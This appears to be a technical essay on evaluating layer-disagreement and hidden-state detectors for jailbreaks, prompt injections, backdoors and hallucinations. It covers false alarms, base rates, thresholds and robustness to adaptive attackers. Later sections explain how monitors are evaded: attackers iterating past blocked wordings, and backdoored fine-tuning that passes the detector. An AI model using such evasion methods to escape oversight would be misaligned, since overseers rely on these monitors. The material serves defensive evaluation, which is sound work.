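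Few studies have measured false alarms, and the available figures come from other kinds of detectors. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on compressed hidden states from each layer, using labelled jailbreaks and benign prompts. At inference time, their system bypasses any layer whose estimated jailbreak probability exceeds 0.7. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, the system stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled the answers to 6 of 100 benign prompts.

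With only 100 prompts, the true rate of spoiled answers could plausibly be from about 3 to 12%. The rate of alarms may be higher, because Kadali and Papalexakis counted a benign prompt as a success if its answer survived, even when the system had bypassed some layers. The benign prompts also came from the same collection as the jailbreaks, so the figure is weak evidence of how the system would handle Welsh or computer code.

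The JailbreakBench result also suggests that harmless inputs may raise false alarms, but it too was reported without an alarm rate. Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the result does not imply more false positives in typical use, where benign prompts are routine requests. That depends on the users, because the benign prompts their score failed to separate from harmful ones included questions about medical waste and an expired visa, which would be routine for a hospital or a legal advice service.

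None of these studies measures how often a layer-disagreement detector flags harmless inputs that differ from its clean examples. A builder can measure this by counting false alarms on separate test sets of harmless code, minority languages and unusual formats, using the threshold chosen from ordinary prompts. If one set produces too many, adding similar examples to the clean data should reduce them, though any attack with a similar trajectory would then be harder to detect. Fitting a separate detector for each language or format limits this problem if there are enough clean examples of each.

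## Checking what the score measures and setting a threshold

Counting false alarms on harmless code or Welsh text shows how often a detector is wrong, but not what it responds to. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may be measuring prompt length. Five checks can expose this error before anyone chooses a threshold, and the one that takes the least work should come first.

The evidence for these checks comes from studies of hidden-state classifiers and output-based scores, none of which tested layer disagreement. The studies show which mistakes are common in this field, but not how large they would be for a disagreement score.

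### Cheap baselines

Once the model has run, four baselines take almost no extra compute: the confidence of the final output, the number of tokens, the perplexity of the text, and a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state. The disagreement features are useful only if adding them to these baselines clearly improves detection.

Length predicts hallucination better on some tasks than on others. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations from the hidden states of a second model that reads the answer. On its test data, length alone had an AUROC of 0.482 for text written from data tables and 0.515 for summaries, but 0.712 for question answering. A pooled figure would hide this difference, so the baselines need separate results for each task.

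Another baseline is a classifier that uses only the text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a classifier using hidden states from the first step of a model's reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier using only the words of that step scored 0.197 lower. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information that the wording does not, although the test on this model had only 89 cases.

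A disagreement score may partly reflect question difficulty, because predictions tend to settle later on hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states help tell right answers from wrong ones beyond what answer length, token confidence and difficulty already show. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little when the test compared answers to different questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A builder can run the same kind of test by sampling several answers to each question and comparing scores only among answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant.

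The hidden-state classifier is probably the hardest baseline to beat. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, plain logistic regression did at least as well as twelve more elaborate classifiers. Almost all of the signal lay along a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, and removing it reduced detection to chance. A disagreement score that does worse than this baseline may still be useful if it needs no labels, but the comparison shows how much detection performance it gives up by doing without them.

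### Controls that match the attack

An attacked prompt is usually longer than a clean one and contains an extra instruction in a particular place. A matched control keeps these features and removes only the malicious content.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) applied this idea to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots and chooses actions on web pages. They replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions and inserted one attack into each, either as a banner drawn on the screenshot or as text in the page's structure or a tool's output. A linear classifier using hidden states from six points in the model separated banner attacks from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998 on 20 held-out sessions.

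They then replaced the attack with three harmless banners at the same position in the same screenshots, and scored them with the same classifier.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

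The classifier rated gibberish as suspicious as an attack, so most of its apparent success came from detecting text in a banner. It may still have responded partly to content, because it ranked attacks above harmless instructions more often than not. The test was too small to settle this, with only five different harmless instructions and a 95% interval of 0.327 to 0.647 for the gibberish comparison.

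For attacks inserted as text, the classifier's AUROCs were 0.705 and 0.771. A logistic regression reached 1.000 using four numbers: the step's position in the session, the session's length, the prompt's length, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean twin. The last number alone guarantees a perfect score, because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. Prompts in real use have no clean twin, so this number would not be available, but it shows that a classifier could score perfectly on this test set by detecting added text, without recognising attacks. When Li and colleagues compared attacks with harmless additions of roughly the same length, the classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.36, so it usually ranked the harmless text as more suspicious.

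The multiple-choice injection experiments with layer-by-layer predictions lacked such controls. For the sentiment prompt, a builder could put each of these in the place of the injected line:

- the same words in random order
- a harmless instruction of equal length, such as one about the format of the answer
- a harmless statement of equal length, such as one about where the review appeared

The important AUROC compares attacks with each control, not with untouched prompts. If the score separates attacks from the scrambled words but not from the harmless instruction, it is detecting instructions, whether or not they are malicious. That could be enough for a document archive where no text should contain commands, but it would cause constant false alarms on support tickets and manuals.

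### Holding out whole datasets

Matched controls remove the differences the builder thought of, and holding out an entire dataset can expose others. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained logistic regressions on hidden states to distinguish attacks from ordinary requests, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The usual method is to train on part of every dataset and test on the rest. Fomin also trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

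| Model | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A builder who relied on the usual test would think the four detectors were almost equally good. The test doesn't show how large the drop is, or that it is about twice as large for the Qwen models.

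The likely cause is that each dataset has its own style, and most contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A classifier that recognises an e-mail from the Enron archive can label it harmless from its style alone. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from the hidden state 89% of the time. But accuracy also dropped on datasets with both labels, including by 12.5 percentage points on one that was almost entirely attacks when Fomin left it out of training. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets or removing the directions that identify them, changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

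Performance on any single dataset is hard to predict. The Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, while the smallest Qwen classifier caught none. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses the same held-out design on 13 benchmarks, so it provides comparable figures for several kinds of hidden-state classifier.

A supervised disagreement detector has fewer features from which to learn to recognise a dataset, perhaps 31 divergences instead of 4,096 hidden-state values. This might reduce the drop in performance on held-out datasets but would not remove it, because layer-by-layer predictions also depend on language and format, which differ between datasets. A one-class detector can be tested in an equivalent way by holding out each clean dataset in turn and counting the false alarms on it. At its default threshold, Fomin's classifier flagged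 0.4% of one harmless collection of instructions and 17.4% of the Enron e-mails.

### Whether the hallucination labels are right

Labels for prompt injection can be reliable because the experimenter knows which prompts contain an injection. Labeling hallucinations requires judging each answer, and many studies do this with a formula called ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. It then calculates what fraction of each text this sequence makes up and combines the two fractions into a score from 0 to 1. Researchers often count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

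If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the shared sequence covers all of the reference but only one of the answer's six words. The score is 0.29, so the formula marks a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "in the year 1986" and the answer is "in the year 1968", three of four words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.75 and passes.

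*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much such errors affect detector results. Three people judged 200 answers from Mistral 7B, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L disagreed with GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge. The people found only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o-mini marked. Including many disputed answers probably makes ROUGE-L look worse than a random sample would, but it is a fair way to decide which grader to trust when the two disagree.

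The study then graded several detectors with both sets of labels. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a collection of questions typed into Google.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank (hidden states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (hidden states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning among sampled answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

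The detector that ranked last with ROUGE-L labels ranked first with the judge's labels. Perplexity's AUROC fell by 31% from its original value; the study reports the fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. On TriviaQA with Llama, however, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored higher with the judge's labels.

Answer length explains much of the inflation. Every answer of more than 100 tokens fell below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not it was right. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it agreed with ROUGE-L partly because both penalised long answers. Repeating sentences in the answers without adding any facts raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

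*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias shared by the detector and the labels shifts the AUROC in a consistent direction instead of adding random noise, so more data would not remove the error. Suppose half of the answers are short and half are long, and half of each group is wrong. A detector that flags every long answer has an AUROC of 0.5. If the automatic grader marks 40% of the short answers and 80% of the long ones as wrong, the same detector's measured AUROC rises to 0.71.

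Even with the judge's better labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. With those labels and a few examples in each prompt, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671 on Llama and 0.693 on Mistral, close to effective rank's 0.678 and 0.697.

Both problems can affect a disagreement score that uses the maximum divergence over an answer. The builder should check a few hundred labels by hand and compare the grader's error rate on short and long answers. Using labels supplied with a dataset, as TriLens does, avoids the need for an automatic grader, but those labels may describe answers that the model would not have written.

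### Shift between test and use

Even with sound labels and held-out datasets, the prompts in the data may differ from those in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they built classifiers that use a model's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and then tested on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long prompts were mostly harmless computer code, and some also contained a harmful request.

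| How the classifier combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averages and maxima have the same weaknesses here as they do for divergences over a long answer, but on a much larger scale. If 20 tokens score 10 and all others score 0, the average is 1.0 in a prompt of 200 tokens and 0.0002 in one of 900,000. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, a detector that uses the highest score raises a false alarm on 0.2% of 200-token prompts and almost every 900,000-token prompt. The ten-token window was a workable compromise for this classifier.

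A detector that reads only the last prompt token avoids both problems, but it can still perform poorly on long inputs. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a detector that compares hidden states with 100 stored examples. Its AUROC was only 0.556 for hallucinations about passages of more than 1,000 tokens, and using separate stored examples for long prompts raised it to just 0.607. According to the paper, one vector at the final token has to summarise the whole passage and retains too little about the answer.

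Inputs can also shift in ways other than length. The plain-average classifier missed 13.7% of single-message attacks but 63.3% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. A builder should therefore have separate test sets for long prompts, later conversation turns, tool output, code and unfamiliar languages. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on different kinds of prompts from those in the final test, which gives a more realistic estimate of how a fixed threshold will perform after a shift.

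### How many alarms will be real

Suppose the detector passes these checks and an operator runs it on 100,000 prompts, 100 of which are attacks. It catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless prompts.

- Real alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 / 5,085 = 1.8%

In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, c the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate, then

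share of alarms that are real = π·c / ( π·c + (1 − π)·f )

For half of the alarms to be real, there can be only 90 false ones, so f must fall to 90 / 99,900, or about 0.09%. Catching every attack instead of 90% would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

AUROC does not show this for two reasons. It compares one attack with one harmless prompt at a time, so it has the same value whether attacks are half of the traffic or a thousandth of it. It also averages over every threshold, and false-alarm rates below 0.09% account for less than a thousandth of that average.

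A detector with a lower AUROC can therefore be much more useful. Suppose detector A scores every attack above 99% of harmless prompts but below the remaining 1%. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it can't catch any attacks without raising about 999 false alarms. Detector B scores 80% of attacks above every harmless prompt and the other 20% at random. Its AUROC is 0.90, but it can catch 80 attacks without a false alarm.

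The same thing happens with real detectors. In the browsing experiment, the AUROC was higher for attacks in tool output (0.771) than for attacks in the page's structure (0.705). Yet catching 95% of the attacks in tool output meant false alarms on 84% of clean steps, compared with 75% for attacks in the page's structure. These rates are imprecise because there were only 20 attacks of each kind.

Fomin's results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much a strict threshold can reduce detection. The table gives the share of attacks caught in datasets left out of training.

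| False alarms on harmless prompts | Jailbreaks | Injections in external text | Injections in tool results | Attempts to extract a password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |
| 3.0% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| 0.4% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is more than four times the rate needed in the worked example. The ranking of methods also changes with the threshold. At a 3.0% false-alarm rate, the hidden-state classifier caught 60.4% of injections in external text, compared with 27.4% for LlamaGuard, a language model trained to judge prompts. At 0.4%, it caught only 20.5%, while PromptGuard 2, a much smaller classifier that reads only the text, caught 37.3%. Nobody has published comparable figures for layer disagreement, and a builder would need its detection rates at a fixed, low false-alarm rate before preferring it to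 a text classifier.

Other summary measures, such as F1, depend on the base rate. F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are real. In *Grounding Probes*, F1 was 0.763 on the full data, where 34.9% of answers contained hallucinations, but about 0.40 on answers from two models that hallucinated about 10% of the time. If these two shares were equal in the full data, the lower base rate alone would reduce F1 to about 0.52, and the rest of the fall would come from worse detection on those two models' answers.

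### Measuring a very low false-alarm rate

A test on 1,000 harmless prompts is too small to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. One false alarm would give a measured rate of 0.1%. With no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after zero events in n independent trials is about 3/n. At that rate, the operator in the worked example would get about 300 false alarms, and only 23% of all alarms would be real.

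Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.09% takes about 3,300 harmless prompts if none raises a false alarm, or 5,300 if one does. Estimating a rate near 0.09% takes more prompts. With 11,100 prompts and 10 false alarms, the 95% interval is roughly 0.04 to 0.17%, so the share of alarms that are real could be from 35 to 68%. Narrowing the interval to within about 20% of the estimate takes 100 false alarms, which requires about 111,000 prompts.

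These numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent. Ten thousand prompts made from 20 templates contain much less information than ten thousand from different users. Li and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling whole browsing sessions, rather than individual steps, to calculate their margins of error. The builder also needs separate sets of prompts for choosing the threshold and measuring the rate. Otherwise, the builder can set the threshold just above the highest harmless score and measure a rate of zero.

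Few published tests of internal signals are large enough to show whether a signal could work at a false-positive rate of 0.09%. Gupta and Tembey compared five signals using 1,000 harmless prompts and did not set a threshold for any of them. Their data can be used to rank the signals, but not to show whether any would work at that rate.

Collecting harmless prompts from live traffic takes less work. An operator can run the detector without acting on its alarms, review every alarm, and estimate the false-alarm rate by dividing the number of false alarms by the number of prompts. If the detector raises 180 alarms on 100,000 prompts, someone has to read only those 180. The review is necessary because some alarms may be real attacks. If 90 of them were, counting all 180 as false would double the estimated rate. This method doesn't measure missed attacks, so the builder still needs a labelled set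 of attacks.

### When to block, review or log

The threshold should depend on what an error costs. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on their validation data:

50 × (false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts) + 5 × (share of attacks missed)

The weights apply to error rates, not to individual prompts. In the worked example, one percentage point of false alarms is 999 prompts, and ten percentage points of missed attacks is 10 attacks. The weights count these as equal, which means accepting about 100 false alarms to catch one more attack. The original threshold, with 5% false alarms and 10% of attacks missed, has a cost of 3.0. A stricter threshold, with 0.09% false alarms and 40% of attacks missed, would have a cost of 2.0, so it would be better under these weights.

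Automatic blocking makes sense when most alarms are real, or when a false alarm does the user little harm. Asking for confirmation before an agent sends an e-mail takes a few seconds, so an operator might accept a system in which only one alarm in ten is real. Wrongly refusing to answer a hospital's question about medical waste does more harm. The operator can also block only actions that would be hard to undo and let the model continue reading or summarising.

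Human review suits a smaller number of uncertain cases. At two minutes each, the 5,085 alarms in the worked example would take about 170 hours to review, while 180 alarms would take six. An operator with limited staff can set the threshold to produce only as many alarms as they can read.

A second automatic check can reduce the queue. Suppose a slower detector examines all 5,085 alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 45% are real. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both react to unusual formatting, more false alarms will pass the second check.

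Kramár and colleagues built a system that set two thresholds on a classifier's score. It passed prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores and sent the rest to a language model. When it sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its weighted error was lower than that of either the classifier or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A layer-disagreement score could replace the classifier's score if it ranks enough attacks above ordinary prompts to make the second check worthwhile.

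If 98% of alarms are false and no second check is available, the operator should only log the scores. Logs can help investigators after an incident, and reviewed alarms provide labelled examples for a better detector. A sudden change in the alarm rate may also mean that users have started sending a new kind of prompt. After a model update, the operator has to recompute the clean averages and the threshold, because the old ones are based on the previous model's hidden states.

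## How well the signal holds against an attacker who adapts

A detector's catch rate on a fixed set of attacks can fall once attackers take the detector into account. How far it falls depends largely on what they know about it. There are four main levels:

- No knowledge: the attacker writes the attack as if no detector existed.
- Existence only: the attacker knows that something monitors the model's internal states, but not what it computes.
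- Verdicts: the attacker can submit attempts and see which ones raise an alarm.
- Full access: the attacker has the model's weights and the detector, and can compute the score of any input.

An attacker who has the model's weights may not know the detector, and can search for text that the model obeys without considering whether a detector would flag it. Because "adaptive" can describe several kinds of attacker, *PIPETTE* (2026), which deals with attacks on agents, uses two terms instead. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, and an "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises the attack over repeated attempts.

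### What published tests let the attacker know

| Test | What the detector reads | Attacker's knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues, injections | Decoded predictions from every layer | None |
| Pettyjohn and colleagues, injections | Decoded predictions from every layer | None |
| Gupta and Tembey, injections | Five internal signals | None |
| Min and colleagues, jailbreaks and injections | Changes in the hidden state between layers | None |
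| Min and colleagues, backdoors (separate test) | Changes in the hidden state between layers | Full access |
| *PIShield*, injections (separate test) | Hidden state at one layer | Full access |

Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks by checking whether the model obeyed, but they never gave the attacker a detector score. The Jacobian lens did little better than chance on successful attacks against Gemma, even though nobody was trying to evade it. Nikolenko and colleagues took their harmful prompts from public collections, so they didn't test evasion of their entropy score either.

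*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which attackers with full access cut the detection rates of several internal-state detectors to near zero. The paper's own detector, which follows hidden states across layers without decoding them into predictions, still caught 85% of attacks.

A literature search found no published test in which an attacker targeted a layer-disagreement score, such as the divergence between a decoded layer and the final output. The search did not cover image classifiers or hallucination detectors. The closest test is by Min and colleagues, who studied backdoors. They compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3, including KL divergence and a token's rank under the logit lens, and chose changes in the hidden state because these best separated triggered prompts from clean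 ones. They reported an adaptive test only for the signal they chose. It is therefore unknown how robust layer disagreement is, but the results for other internal signals suggest its robustness would be low against an attacker with full access.

### Why a normal score guarantees nothing

Llama-3-8B's 32 layers produce about 131 million hidden-state values when processing a 1,000-token prompt. A detector that uses the last token might reduce these to 31 divergences between earlier layers and the final output, then combine them into one score. A vast number of different computations give the same score, and the detector passes all of them if that score is below the threshold. Guaranteeing detection would require proving that every harmful input scores above the threshold.

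For some attacks, no such proof is possible. Suppose an email from a customer's account tells an assistant to cancel Friday's delivery. The customer may have written it, or a rival who has broken into the account may have. The model receives the same tokens in both cases, so its hidden states and every score computed from them are identical.

Many attacks also leave an ordinary trajectory even when the attacker makes no attempt at evasion. This may be why detection was weak on the knowledge tasks, where the attacker used the same fixed sentence as on the easy ones. Min and colleagues found a clearer case when they inserted two kinds of command, plain text and malicious code, into e-mails and programming questions. Their detector flagged every plain-text command and every malicious-code command in an e-mail. But on Llama-3-8B it flagged only 43% of the malicious-code commands in programming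 questions, with false alarms on 17% of clean questions. In one missed case, the attacked question scored 3.65, below both the 4.24 for its clean version and the threshold of 5.57. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same method caught all the code attacks.

The same score was also nearly useless for detecting wrong answers. On questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC for distinguishing questions answered wrongly from those answered correctly ranged from 0.475 to 0.580 across three models.

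Keeping the detector secret makes deliberate evasion harder, but it doesn't help catch attacks that happen to look ordinary. To find those, a builder needs more varied test attacks, especially ones that resemble the legitimate content around them.

Accidental misses can also become more common over time. Suppose attackers use 100 wordings equally often and the detector blocks 90 of them. Attackers who see only which attempts worked will drop the blocked wordings and reuse the other ten. The detector's catch rate then falls from 90% to zero, although nobody has learned how it works or even that it exists.

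### What an outsider can't easily do

The signal still has some value despite these weaknesses. Someone who plants a command in a web page usually has no access to the hidden states of the model that will read it, so they can't compute the score. They may also never find out whether an attempt raised an alarm. A test that gives the attacker full access is therefore harder on the detector than most outside attacks would be.

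An attacker's text also has to change what the model does while keeping the score normal, and these aims can conflict. In the full-access test of *PIShield*, the detector still missed few attacks, and the paper reports that pushing the model towards the attacker's answer made the prompt easier to detect. A disagreement score might benefit from the same conflict if an attack can work only by making late layers overwrite an earlier prediction. But an attack that changes the prediction early may leave little disagreement to measure.

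Some detectors depend on a secret that even a well-informed attacker lacks. *DataSentinel* (2025) builds on known-answer detection, where the secret is a string that the model must repeat. Its adaptive test gives the attacker both models and the set of possible strings, but not the string in use. A disagreement score has no equivalent secret. Its builder can keep the clean examples and the choice of layers private, but an attacker can guess that the clean examples resemble ordinary prompts. If the model is public, the attacker can also run a copy and read its layers, so an outsider is at the greatest disadvantage when the weights are private.

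### Training a model on the score

A developer might try to reduce hallucinations by training a model to have less disagreement between its layers. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. Halfway through, it gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, but its final output gives Canberra 0.1 and Sydney 0.9. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is 0.148 nats. Training can reduce this to zero by changing the final output to match the middle layer, which corrects the answer. It can also change the middle layer to match the final output, which leaves the answer wrong and the detector unable to catch it. The divergence is zero in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the correct answer.

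In the backdoor test by Min and colleagues, the adaptive attacker is a malicious trainer. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to give hostile replies when a prompt contained a trigger, and added a penalty for high detector scores on triggered prompts. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that passed the detector, first for the version that uses all layers and then for a version that uses only one.

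| Penalty in training | One-word trigger | Longer phrase as trigger | Instruction as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak | 0 / 27.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Medium | 15.5 / 97.0 | 2.0 / 98.5 | 0 / 35.0 |
| Strong | 16.5 / 90.0 | 4.0 / 97.0 | 76.5 / 100 |

Reading every layer helped a lot, presumably because the training had to make all of them look normal at once, but it did not make the detector safe. With the instruction trigger, no prompts got past the detector at the medium penalty, but 76.5% did at the strong penalty, so perfect detection at one setting did not reliably predict detection at the next.

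Min and colleagues suggest that the attacker faces a natural limit, because a stronger penalty might stop the backdoor from working. The results for the other two triggers fit this, but the experiment covered only one model and one harmful behaviour. It also measured how many triggered prompts passed the detector, not how many produced hostile replies, so it doesn't show how reliably each backdoor still worked.

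A well-meaning developer can apply similar pressure without putting the score into the training loss. If a team repeatedly discards model versions with high disagreement, it may select one whose faults the detector misses. It is safer to use correct answers or observed behaviour as the training target and keep the disagreement score for monitoring. It also helps to check the score against graded answers from time to time. If disagreement falls but the error rate doesn't, the score no longer tracks errors.

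### What a claim of robustness should report

"Robust to adaptive attacks" says little without the conditions of the test. A useful report includes:

- What the attacker knew about the model and the detector, how many attempts they had, and what feedback they received after each one. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses failed attempts to revise an attack, because resistance to fixed text does not show resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.
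- Whether the attack targeted this detector's own score. *Learning to Verify* (2026) follows this rule for every detector it compares on image classifiers. Otherwise a detector may look strong only because the attacker was trying to evade a different one.
- Results for both existing and adaptive attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that a detector's apparent effectiveness can differ greatly between the two.
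- The threshold and its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues set thresholds on 200 harmless prompts before testing, with a target of 5% false alarms.
- The definition of a successful attack, fixed before the test starts.
- Whether the system still completed the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts it as a failure when an agent detects an injection but abandons its legitimate task.

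The report should also give the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection, and the evaluator should count these attacks directly. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the attack's success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses. That product is correct only if the detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often. But all five signals that Gupta and Tembey tested separated one of these groups from harmless prompts better than the other. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed, and the detector catches 50 of the 60 failures but only 10 of the 40 successes. It misses 40 attacks in all, so the product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, although 30% of the attacks succeeded undetected.

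Even a careful test shows only what one attacker achieved with one method. If none of 300 independent attempts gets through, the true success rate of that method is probably below 1%. A better method might succeed far more often, and a margin of error calculated from the 300 attempts doesn't cover that possibility.

### What a defender can do

An operator should keep scores private, because an attacker who sees them can tell whether each change to an input helped, even when the verdict stays the same. Error messages should not reveal which check an input failed. Verdicts are harder to hide, since a user notices when the system refuses a request, but the operator can limit repeated attempts and review accounts that trigger many alarms. These steps make an attack more work, but the operator should still test the detector as if the attacker knew how it worked, as *PIPETTE* does, because designs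 leak and many are published.

A second detector helps most when it relies on a different kind of evidence. Suppose one detector misses 20% of attacks and another misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6% of attacks pass both. If the second detector also misses every attack that the first one misses, 20% still pass. Two scores computed from the same hidden states are more likely to fail together than a disagreement score and one based on the agent's actions. *DriftNet* (2026) detects injections from logs of an agent's tool calls, without reading the model's internal states. An attacker who made the layer predictions look normal would still have to make the resulting actions look normal. Adding a detector also produces more false alarms. If each detector raises them on 1% of harmless inputs and either one can stop the agent, the combined rate could be close to 2%.

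Any change to the model requires a new test, because results such as the tuned lens's advantage on Pythia often don't carry over to other models. In the backdoor experiments by Min and colleagues, the most informative layer was in the last third of Gemma-2 for 11 of 14 backdoors, but in the middle third of Llama-3 for 7 of 14. A new use also requires a new test. The experiments' clean examples of general instructions did not work as a baseline for e-mails or programming questions, and even with matching examples the false-alarm rate was 13 to 19% instead of the intended 10%. After a model update, the operator should also run a new adaptive attack, because attacks saved from an earlier test targeted the old model's hidden states.
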